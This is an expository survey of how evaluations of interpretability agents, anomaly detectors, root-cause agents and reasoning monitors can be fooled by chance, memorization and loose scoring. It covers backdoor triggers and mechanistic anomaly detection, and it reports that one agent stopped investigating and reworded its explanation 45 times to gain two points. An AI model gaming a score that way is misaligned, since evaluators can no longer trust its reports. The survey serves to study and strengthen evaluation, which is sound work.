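Haklay and colleagues took six circuits from published studies. Two perform IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. A third performs the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other three involve completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and recalling what is in a box. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups and described what each group does.

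The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. For each component, it receives example prompts, the position in the sentence where the component acts, and some initial measurements. It then proposes several hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, and repeats this until it settles on an explanation. It can check which earlier words a head attends to, translate a head's output directly into word predictions, or patch in activity from other prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

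In a one-shot baseline, the same model received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and had to give an explanation straight away.

The judge model, GPT-5, read each explanation and chose the human description that it matched. The researchers calculated three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the right human description.
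- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's groups. If the agent groups heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.7, and the judge matches the group's description to the name movers, the group scores 2/3, because 10.7 is not a name mover. The final score is the average over all groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the human ones in whatever way gives the most overlap, and counts the share of components that end up in the right group.

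The agent and the baseline both did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent did about as well as the baseline, so designing its own experiments did not consistently improve its results.

### A short list of possible answers

The judge chooses from a short list of descriptions, which makes a correct match by chance more likely. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has six descriptions, so a random choice would be right 17% of the time. In the box task, 40 of the 64 heads are "value fetchers", which retrieve the object in the box. Describing every head that way would score about 62%.

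The information the agent receives can raise the chance rate further. In the IOI circuit, different groups of heads act at different positions in the sentence. A system given the six roles and the position of each head could label 10 of the 18 heads correctly by choosing the most common role at each position.

The Greater-Than circuit is even easier. It contains eight attention heads, which all find the starting year, and four MLP layers, which all compare years. MLP layers, unlike heads, process each position in the text separately. Anyone who knows this difference could correctly guess the roles of all 12 components without running an experiment.

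Matching to the nearest description also hides mistakes. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 finds the person who is not performing the action and promotes that person's name. A judge could reasonably match this to the name movers, even though in the original account the S-inhibition heads do part of this by steering 9.9 away from the repeated name. The agent also concluded that 9.9 carries structural information instead of particular names, although the original study had shown that it copies names, and the score would not reflect that error either.

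### Human descriptions that fail a second look

The agent sometimes disagrees with the published description and may be right. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

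This casts doubt on the label but does not refute it, because the head might behave more consistently on IOI sentences, and 42% could still be far above the figure for a typical head.

The researchers also tested the 40 value fetchers on 500 examples. Only 12 of them attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. The best head did so in 90% of examples and the worst in 2%. Some of the heads may contribute in another way, but an agent that examined the worst one carefully could lose credit for describing what it saw.

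### Remembering the answer or working it out

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without showing it any experimental results, and it reproduced the published answer. It correctly listed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers and named all four S-inhibition heads. It also named the three duplicate-token heads, but added two that do not belong to that group. GPT-5, the judge, could also reproduce much of the circuit.

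This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analyses, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it still made mistakes. One of the few visible signs was a one-shot explanation of head 9.9 that used the phrase "name mover".

Claude did not recall the circuit for the box task and said so every time. But it suggested that early heads link each object to its box, and that later heads use the question to find the right object and copy it to the output, which is broadly what the published study found. Its guesses about location were much worse. It put retrieval in layers 8 to 11, but the heads that do it, the value fetchers, are in layers 14 to 29. This error would not lower its score in this evaluation, because the researchers supply the location.

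### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the systems were using their experimental results on IOI, Haklay and colleagues gradually scrambled the results. For a noise level α between 0 and 1, the systems saw:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head's output assigns "Mary" a probability of 0.90, and shuffling moves that value to "carpet", leaving "Mary" with almost nothing. At α = 0.7, the system receives about 0.27 for "Mary" and 0.63 for "carpet". At α = 1, it receives almost no evidence for "Mary".

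The researchers tested noise levels of 0 and 1, and several from 0.5 to 0.9, with three random seeds. Accuracy changed little up to 0.7 and then fell substantially for both systems.

The fall shows that the systems' answers depended on the evidence. If they had simply recited the published roles, scrambling the results should have made no difference.

It does not show that the agent made no use of memory. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed misleading results even while knowing the right answer. It could also have used good results to recognize which of the roles it remembered a head had. In that case its accuracy would depend on both the evidence and its memory.

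The flat stretch up to 0.7 is just as ambiguous, because the systems might have relied on memory or might have found the real pattern despite the noise. In the example, "Mary" still stands out at 0.27, and if the shuffling puts the false peak on a different word in each prompt, the correct name is the only consistent pattern.

A more direct test of how high a score memory and guesswork can produce would give the system only the task and the head's number, with no experimental results, and score its explanation in the usual way. The one-shot baseline cannot provide this figure because it includes experimental results. The scrambling test covered only IOI, so it gives little evidence about guessing on circuits that Claude had not memorized.

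### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's predictions.

Each attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using a standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. They defined the distance between the heads as the average of the two effects over 40 prompts.

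They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20 scores 0.50. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with another group than with its own. The table gives the average scores.

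| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones, which suggests the test measures something real. In every task except IOI in Pythia-160M, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the published ones. On object colours, though, even the published groups scored only 0.02, so either those groups are loose or the test is not very sensitive there. Two heads with the same function might also fail the swap because they are in different layers and receive their inputs in different forms.

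The test cannot check the content of an explanation, because the calculation never uses it. An agent could put the name movers in the right group, claim that they repeat whichever name came first, and receive the same score as an agent with the correct explanation. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved.

### Circuits with known programs

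An evaluator can avoid both memorized answers and doubtful human labels by using networks built to follow a known program. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does this with 84 small networks containing 163 labelled components. It leaves out two IOI networks because agents might remember the answer.

In one network, an MLP layer detects whether each letter is an "x", and an attention head in the next layer calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An agent has to describe what each component does, give it one of five general labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and say what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models compare the descriptions with the answer key, and the lower of their scores counts.

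Khan and colleagues built HyVE, an agent that observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the network. They ran it with four models.

| Model | Correct label | Description quality | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The labels look much easier to get right than the descriptions, partly because the type of component narrows the choice. Three of the labels apply only to MLP layers and two only to heads. Calling every MLP layer a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, which is only slightly below Qwen's 67%. Correcting for guessing, with 64% as the chance rate, lowers Claude's score from 79% to about 42% and Qwen's to about 8%.

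The descriptions are harder to guess, but they do not show whether an agent tested its explanation. When the researchers removed HyVE's testing stage, description quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. An agent that makes a good first guess can therefore score nearly as high as one that also checks its guess.

The task score requires even less. On 31 of the networks, the general-purpose agent Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In another four, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

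Performance on these small networks may also be a poor predictor of performance on natural ones. In a case study of how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, human raters accepted eight of Claude's ten component descriptions and six of GPT-5.4's, but only one of Gemini's. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, often mistook activity that merely accompanied the right answer for the cause of that answer. Because the case study covers a single circuit, the reversal is only a reason to be cautious about relying on the benchmark's ranking.

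One response is to score the investigation as well as its conclusion. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. This would give credit for work that final-answer scores don't measure, although an agent can follow a sound procedure and still reach the wrong explanation.

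### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

An explanation should also help predict behavior on inputs that the explainer has not seen. Researchers already score descriptions of individual neurons this way. In a typical version, from *NeuronScope* (2026), a language model uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on new text. The score measures how closely these predictions correlate with the neuron's real activity.

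Scoring an explanation by its predictions requires no human answer key. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a judge could compare explanations with reference descriptions for only one of three kinds of internal activity, but prediction scores were available for all three. This method also penalizes explanations that sound right but make false predictions. However, researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the score, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that papers often use different measures without a theoretical justification.

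A high score may not depend on the explanation at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a popular test on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the inside of language models. In the test, a language model is given passages with some words marked and has to decide whether those words fit the explanation of a feature, a pattern of activity that researchers extract from a network. In the positive examples, the marked words activated the feature. In the negative examples, a program chose the words, marking an average of 3.6 per passage compared with 1.9 in the positive ones.

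A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. The rule had an advantage because it was given the number of words the program marked in the negative examples. A version without that information still scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

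The language models did not seem to be counting marks, so Chen does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 84% means little when a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores 90%. A better test used passages cut at random points, without marks, and compared each real explanation with one shuffled from another feature. The average correlation was 0.33 for the real explanations and 0.01 for the shuffled ones, so the score in this test depended on the explanation.

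Predicting a whole model's answers has a similar weakness. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples. The classifier got half of these wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several data sets, the language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have anticipated many of its errors. Explanations added little to their scores.

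The researchers then replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_1", so that the language models would need the explanations. The best-scoring explanation revealed which class each code stood for but did not describe how the classifier worked.

A cruder explanation can also get a higher prediction score than a more careful one. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features by human experts, an AI agent and a standard automatic method. When a language model used them to predict which passages would activate each feature, the experts' explanations scored 58%, the agent's 81% and the automatic method's 85%. For one feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while an expert's explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

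The experts had tried to include weaker activations and exceptions, which made their explanations harder for the language model to apply. For another feature, the expert's description of its effect on the next word scored 55%, while a description of the text that activates it scored 85.5%. Because the test covers only when a feature is active, explaining what the feature does earns no credit. The agent adapted to this incentive, and on one feature it stopped investigating and reworded its explanation 45 times to try to gain two points.

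The scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the procedure for two models and found that the procedure accounted for most of the variation in scores. Comparing scores across papers is therefore risky, even if each score depends on the explanations.

Asking an agent to predict the result of an intervention comes closer to testing whether it understands a mechanism. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents predict how a language model's behaviour would change after edits to its prompt. Some agents could use tools that read the model's internal activity, while others saw only the transcript. The two groups predicted equally well, so a good prediction was not evidence that an agent had learned anything from the model's internal activity.

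## Anomaly detection: an alarm in the right window or region

Unlike interpretability agents, which have to submit an explanation, most anomaly detectors submit only an alarm that marks a stretch of time or part of an image as abnormal. Evaluators compare the alarm's position with that of a known anomaly, so the score depends heavily on how much of the anomaly the alarm has to cover.

### Full credit for one flagged point

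A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a server's response time recorded every minute. The simplest way to score a detector is to treat each point separately and calculate F1 from precision and recall, using points instead of files.

Scoring each time point separately can be too strict. If a server misbehaves for three hours, an engineer needs one alert, not one for every minute. Researchers therefore adopted *point adjustment*, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any of them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes this method as having been the field's default for years.

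Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including five anomalous segments of 200 points each. A detector ignores the data and flags 1% of the points at random. The probability that it flags at least one point in a given segment is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

On average, point adjustment therefore gives the detector credit for about 866 of the 1,000 anomalous points, although it flags only 10 of them.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
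|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points credited | 10 | 866 |
| Normal points flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

In nearly half of all runs, the detector would hit all five segments and get an adjusted F1 of about 0.96. Long segments are easier to hit. If the same 1,000 anomalous points were split into 100 segments of 10, the adjusted F1 would be only about 0.16.

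*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, showed that the problem affects real benchmarks. With point adjustment, random scores beat the existing methods on every data set but one. On SWaT, a set of recordings from a water-treatment plant, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with adjustment and 0.216 without it. The unadjusted figure is well above the 0.02 in the example because the paper used the alarm threshold that gave the best score. In the example, a threshold low enough to flag every point would already give an F1 of 0.18.

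### What newer metrics do instead

One remedy is to calculate precision before the adjustment, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out. The random detector's precision then stays at 0.10, and its F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.18. One alert per incident is still enough for full recall, but the true positives added by the adjustment no longer offset the false alarms when precision is calculated.

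Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K set to 20, the random detector would have to flag 40 points in a 200-point segment, but it flags only two on average.

Other metrics give partial credit for alarms close to an anomaly. Affiliation scores depend on how near the flagged points are to real anomalies. Volume under the surface (VUS) combines results across many alarm thresholds and several widths of tolerance around each anomaly. VUS-ROC compares hits with false alarms, while VUS-PR compares precision with recall.

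Lyu tested these metrics with detectors that had no information about where the anomalies were. On 250 time series, he counted how often such a detector reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. He also simulated a researcher who makes several attempts and reports only the best.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
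| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All four metrics are fairly reliable if researchers report a single run. Reporting the best of several runs has the same effect as allowing more guesses, and it inflates affiliation and ROC scores the most. In a typical series from this collection, only 0.34% of the points are anomalous, so a random detector's precision stays close to 0.34% in every run. Its ROC score varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many runs can look impressive. The six real detectors were fairly simple, however, and random runs would match a stronger detector less often.

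Even a metric on which random detectors can't score well compares only the positions of alarms and labeled anomalies. Suppose a failing disk slows a server at 2 a.m., when a nightly backup also runs. A detector that reacted to the backup would get the same credit as one that reacted to the disk, but an engineer who relied on the first detector might reschedule the backup and leave the failing disk in place.

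### Regions of an image

In images, evaluators usually compare a marked region with the real one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a radiologist draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a lesion, and a system draws one of the same size 40 pixels to the right. The boxes share 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 0.43. An evaluator who requires at least 0.5 would count this as a miss.

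With a pointing score, the system's mark only has to fall inside the reference region. The centre of the system's box is 40 pixels from the centre of the lesion's box, close enough to fall inside it, so the same answer would count as a hit.

As in the mammogram study, a larger region is easier to hit by chance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026, *MedHal-Loc*) measured this effect in medical text by planting one error in each of about 300 statements and checking whether the part each detector ranked as most suspicious overlapped the error. A detector that ranked whole sentences succeeded 81.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a randomly chosen sentence. One that ranked clauses succeeded only 62.0% of the time, but a random clause would succeed 41.7% of the time, so the clause detector beat chance by a larger margin.

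Another system, which broke each statement into small linked facts, ranked second of five at detecting errors. It located the errors in 39.3% of the statements, not significantly better than the 36.0% for a random choice. Its developers had called this design explainable because it ties every verdict to a specific fact.

Some errors have no specific location. Chen and colleagues tried to locate errors that models had made on their own, rather than planted ones, and a human expert accepted only one of 18 proposed locations. Most of the statements reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no single phrase was at fault.

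### The right part of the X-ray

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) at Harrison.ai used a pointing score to examine the company's radiology model. They mapped the image regions that the model drew on for each answer and counted a hit when the highlighted region fell within the reference region for the finding. They rejected overlap scores for this purpose because a model can use the right area without tracing a lesion's exact outline.

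| X-rays | Right region | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest (MS-CXR) | 90.2% | 61.2% |
| Fractures (FracAtlas) | 78.7% | 90.2% |

Mall and colleagues interpret the chest result as evidence of "genuine visual grounding", meaning that the model's answers depend on the relevant part of the image. They compare the wrong answers to cognition errors, in which a radiologist sees an abnormality but misinterprets it.

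The second interpretation matters more for an evaluator. The model gave the wrong answer in 38.8% of the chest cases but missed the region in only 9.8%. Even if every missed region came with a wrong answer, the model found the right region but gave the wrong answer in 29.0% of the cases. An evaluation that gives credit for location would count these as successes.

Both interpretations assume that the maps show what the model used, and the fracture results cast some doubt on this. The model gave the right answer more often than its map marked the right region, so in at least 11.5% of the cases it answered correctly while the map marked the wrong region. Mall and colleagues compare the missed regions to search errors, in which a radiologist never looks at the abnormality. A radiologist who never looked at a fracture would usually fail to report it, but the model was right in more than half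 of the cases where its map marked the wrong region.

Perhaps the maps left out something the model used, or the model recognized fractures from other signs, such as swelling. The choice of cases may also have raised its score. Location can be scored only on X-rays with a marked fracture, so if the question was whether the X-ray showed a fracture, a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score.

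The chest maps could also hit the right region without showing that the model had detected the abnormality. The maps change with the question, so a question about a collapsed lung might make the map highlight the area where collapsed lungs usually appear. The report doesn't give the hit rate expected by chance. Comparing each map with the marked region from another patient with the same condition would show how many hits could be explained by the condition's typical location. Covering the highlighted region and asking the question again would test whether the answer depends on that region.

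Publishing both scores at least shows the gap between them. MMAD, a benchmark of images of manufactured products, likewise has separate multiple-choice questions about whether an item is defective, where the defect is and what type it is. A model that finds a scratch on a circuit board but calls it a crack would get the location question right but the type question wrong. Even the correct type doesn't identify the cause, so a factory that wants to prevent scratches still has to find out which machine is making them.

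### Tracing a failure through a cloud system

A large online service consists of many smaller services that depend on one another. If a database slows down, the payment service may stall while waiting for it, and the checkout page may then fail. The most severe alarm can therefore come from a service that has no fault of its own. Root cause analysis is the search for the original fault.

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 335 failures in a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with more than 68 GB of logs and measurements. Each query gives a half-hour window and asks for one or more of three things: the component that failed first, the time the failure began and the reason for it. An answer earns a point only if every requested element is correct.

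The prompt lists the possible components and reasons, so no one has to judge free text, but this also makes the reason easier to guess. The bank's failures involved 14 components and eight reasons, so a random choice among these would get the component right 7% of the time and the reason right 12.5% of the time.

The best system, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 16.8% of the queries for one element, 9.1% of those for two and none of those for all three. That model dates from 2024, but *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

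These results do not show how much harder it is to give the reason, because a query for two elements might require only the component and the time. The published percentages also imply that just 43 queries required all three elements. A system with a 7% chance of solving each such query would have about a one in twenty chance of solving none of the 43.

In one of the paper's examples, the query asked only which component had caused a failure at the bank. The agent correctly named a server, Tomcat01, but blamed lost network packets when the real reason was slow network traffic. Because the query didn't ask for the reason, the scorer ignored the agent's explanation and marked the answer correct.

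### Requiring the causal path

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, records how each of 500 failures spread. Each failure began with a deliberately introduced fault, so the researchers knew the cause and could trace its effects step by step to the visible symptom. They tested 11 models.

| Requirement | Average success |
|---|---|
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
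| A correct service with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |
| Exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% |

If all three figures are shares of the same cases, about one in five of the correct services agents named came without a verified path. If the 61.5% covers only cases with a correct service, the share is nearly two in five. Either way, the loose location rule matters more than the missing path. Agents got credit for naming at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but in most of those they also named a wrong service or missed another cause.

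In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored the path in more detail. They compared the affected services an agent reported with those on the known path (node F1), and did the same for the directed links between services (edge F1).

In the database example, the true links run from the database to payments and from payments to checkout. Suppose an agent reports links from the database to payments and from the database directly to checkout. The agent names all three services, so its node F1 is 1. Only one of its two links is correct, so its edge F1 is 0.5. An engineer who believed the report might connect checkout to a backup database, which would not help because checkout is waiting for payments.

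Across 5,000 investigations by AI agents, Lu and colleagues found that agents had more trouble reconstructing the links between services than the set of services involved, even when they had correctly identified the source of the fault. In one failed investigation, an agent reached the faulty service but never examined its measurements. It then went back to the symptom and blamed a service that the fault had merely affected.

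The researchers identified recurring mistakes in these failures, such as overlooking or misreading evidence, and built a tool to guard against them. On two other benchmarks, the tool raised the share of correctly identified sources by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the setup.

A correct path is still weaker evidence than it looks. Agents report the path themselves at the end of an investigation, and the links they list do not have to come from their queries, so an agent could fill in likely links from its knowledge of which services call each other. The path also starts at the faulty service, which means it can be correct without explaining why the database slowed down. *DataTrace* addresses part of this problem in data pipelines by scoring the evidence and reasoning behind an answer, and uses that score as a training reward.

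### Alarms about a model's reasons

An alarm can be warranted even when an output is correct. Suppose an attacker has secretly trained an image classifier to answer "cat" whenever a yellow square appears in the corner. Given a photograph of a cat with a yellow square, the classifier answers correctly because of the square, so checking its answer against the correct label would not reveal the problem.

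*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to catch such cases. A monitor compares how a network produced an output with how it handles trusted examples, and flags the output if the two differ too much. It does not identify why they differ. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that researchers may not need to describe each mechanism in depth as long as they can detect anomalies. They would still need a reliable way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins.

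*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for a model's output. Ordinary cat photographs should account well for the answer "cat" on another ordinary cat photograph, but poorly if a yellow square triggered the answer. On BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks like this one, the method scored 0.93 on a measure of how well a defence works, and the next best scored 0.83.

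Results on language models are less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector on models with planted quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

An alarm of this kind doesn't show what set it off, even when it is justified. A harmless photograph might also differ from the trusted examples, perhaps because of strange lighting. If a photograph has both strange lighting and a yellow square, an evaluation would credit the alarm whichever one set it off.

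An unexplained alarm is most useful when the same response is right whatever caused it, and when false alarms do little harm. Johnston and colleagues propose using alarms to find suspicious training data, which developers could investigate or discard. An operator could also withhold a flagged answer and send the question to a more trusted model.

Real anomalies may be rare, so the amount of work each false alarm creates matters. Suppose one output in 10,000 has an abnormal cause, and a monitor flags 95% of these and 1% of normal outputs. For every 10,000 outputs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. Sending the flagged questions to another model would add about 1% to the number of questions answered. If a specialist instead spent an hour on each alarm, finding one real case would take about 100 hours.

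The owner of the image classifier could block every flagged photograph without knowing about the yellow square. But the owner would have to find out what triggers the attack to work out which earlier answers it had affected, or to warn other people who use the same model.

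## Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its internal activity. A second model, called a monitor, can read a worked solution or the record of an agent's actions and identify the first step that contains an error. Evaluators ask for the first error because later steps are hard to grade. If a solution calculates *x* as 2 when it should be 3, the next ten lines may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number.

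### Scoring the step, with and without the reason

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had monitors read 3,400 solutions to maths problems and give the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if they found none. One problem is to find the angle between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The answer key gives that step as the first error. A monitor that gave the same step would get full credit even if it wrongly explained the error by saying that angles above 180° have no cosine.

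Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators only to locate the first error, because they considered classifying errors intractable. Even then, they discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts gave the same answer, so the benchmark probably contains clearer errors than usual.

A year earlier, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had required monitors to explain the error as well as find it. Human graders checked the explanation whenever a monitor named the right step. The table shows the results on 1,573 faulty solutions to school maths problems.

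| Monitor | Right step | Right step and reason | Share of right steps explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 82% |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B, trained for the task | 327 | 99 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 | 41% |

Claude 2 and the specially trained Llama 2 found almost the same number of faulty steps, but Claude 2 explained nearly twice as many. In another test, the small model Phi-3 named the faulty step more often than the much larger DeepSeek-V2 (32.9% to 26.8%), but DeepSeek-V2 scored higher when the reason also had to be right (23.8% to 18.0%).

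In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. The solution correctly arrives at 12 bags, then adds 1/4 to get 12.25. Claude 3 Sonnet identified the step with the error, but said the solution should have subtracted 1/4 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75. That would give about 11.8 bags instead of 12.

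Zeng and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and it was more lenient than the human graders. It accepted 139 of the trained Llama 2's explanations, while the humans accepted 99.

These models are all long out of date, but newer models can also find the right place without recognizing what is wrong there. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) covers 15 models that read medical notes containing an error, along with corrected versions of the same notes. On one test set, the models cited the erroneous sentence 69% of the time. But they often called the corrected note erroneous too, as did most of the models that saw the repaired FreeBSD function. When a model called both versions erroneous, it had still pointed to the right sentence in the faulty note about 70% of the time.

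Even naming the right step is still difficult in long agent records. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on real agent runs of up to 200 steps. The best results were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use.

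### Monitors that know the answer

In the hardest part of ProcessBench, 51.8% of solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. A monitor with access to the answer might therefore look better at checking arguments than it is.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* with 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Three models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists marked the first false step in most of them, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. In the final labels, 83 solutions had a wrong answer, 24 reached the right answer despite a false step, and 130 had no error.

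Eight monitors read the solutions, first without the reference answer and later with it. The table shows their results on the 107 faulty solutions.

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged no step | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Flagged a step after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Flagged the first error | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Flagged a step before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |

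If a flag anywhere in a faulty solution had counted as a success, much as point adjustment counts a flag anywhere in an anomaly, the score would have risen from 61.7% to 83.5%. But exact hits rose by only 11.7 points, while late flags rose by 13.8 points.

Monitors may flag errors late because they work backwards from the conclusion. A monitor that has information that the conclusion is wrong might stop at the first suspicious step it reaches, even though the original error came earlier. Yeadon and colleagues say their results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

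Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake can also look plausible until a later step exposes it. They tested a method that checks each step only against what came before. On arithmetic puzzles, its score fell from 99.4% on the shallowest to 46.6% on the deepest. The score of their own method, which also checks whether each step supports the next, fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

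In the physics study, most of the improvement from giving monitors the correct answer came from comparing final answers. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share fell by 8.3 points, though a fall of that size could be chance. A program that only compared final answers could not identify a false step, but it would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. The monitors averaged 0.796 when they had the answer.

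The researchers then kept the solutions the same and changed the reference answer they gave to seven of the monitors. Without a reference answer, these monitors had found the exact first error in 177 cases. When the researchers presented the solution's own wrong answer as correct, the monitors approved the solution in 98 of those cases. When given the true answer, they approved it in only two.

They also gave monitors a false answer that contradicted a sound solution. The monitors raised 199 new flags, of which 165 named a step in the middle of the argument instead of the conclusion. A precise location is therefore weak evidence that the monitor found a fault there. Each monitor had to write a one-sentence reason for its verdict, but the location score did not use it.

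### Allowing a flag to be one step off

Neighbouring steps can both be reasonable choices for the first error. When six annotators tried out the labelling scheme, pairs of them chose the same step 43.4% of the time and were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. It therefore seems fair to give a monitor credit for flagging a step next to the labelled one.

A wider target is easier to hit by luck, though, as with the mammograms. In a ten-step solution, a random flag has a 10% chance of hitting the exact step, but on average a 28% chance of landing within one step of it. Yeadon and colleagues calculated a chance rate for each monitor by keeping the solutions it had flagged and picking the step at random. The chance rates in this table follow from their published scores.

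| | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Without the answer: observed | 26% | 37% |
| Without the answer: chance rate | 8% | 21% |
| Without the answer: corrected score | 0.199 | 0.201 |
| With the answer: observed | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer: chance rate | 11% | 29% |
| With the answer: corrected score | 0.306 | 0.321 |

For monitors without the answer, the tolerance raised the observed score by 11.1 points and the chance rate by 13.6 points. For monitors with the answer, the increases were 13.9 and 18.5 points. After the usual correction for guessing, the tolerance made almost no difference, so the extra hits are no evidence that the monitors had nearly found the error. Even after the correction, knowing the answer helped both with and without the tolerance.

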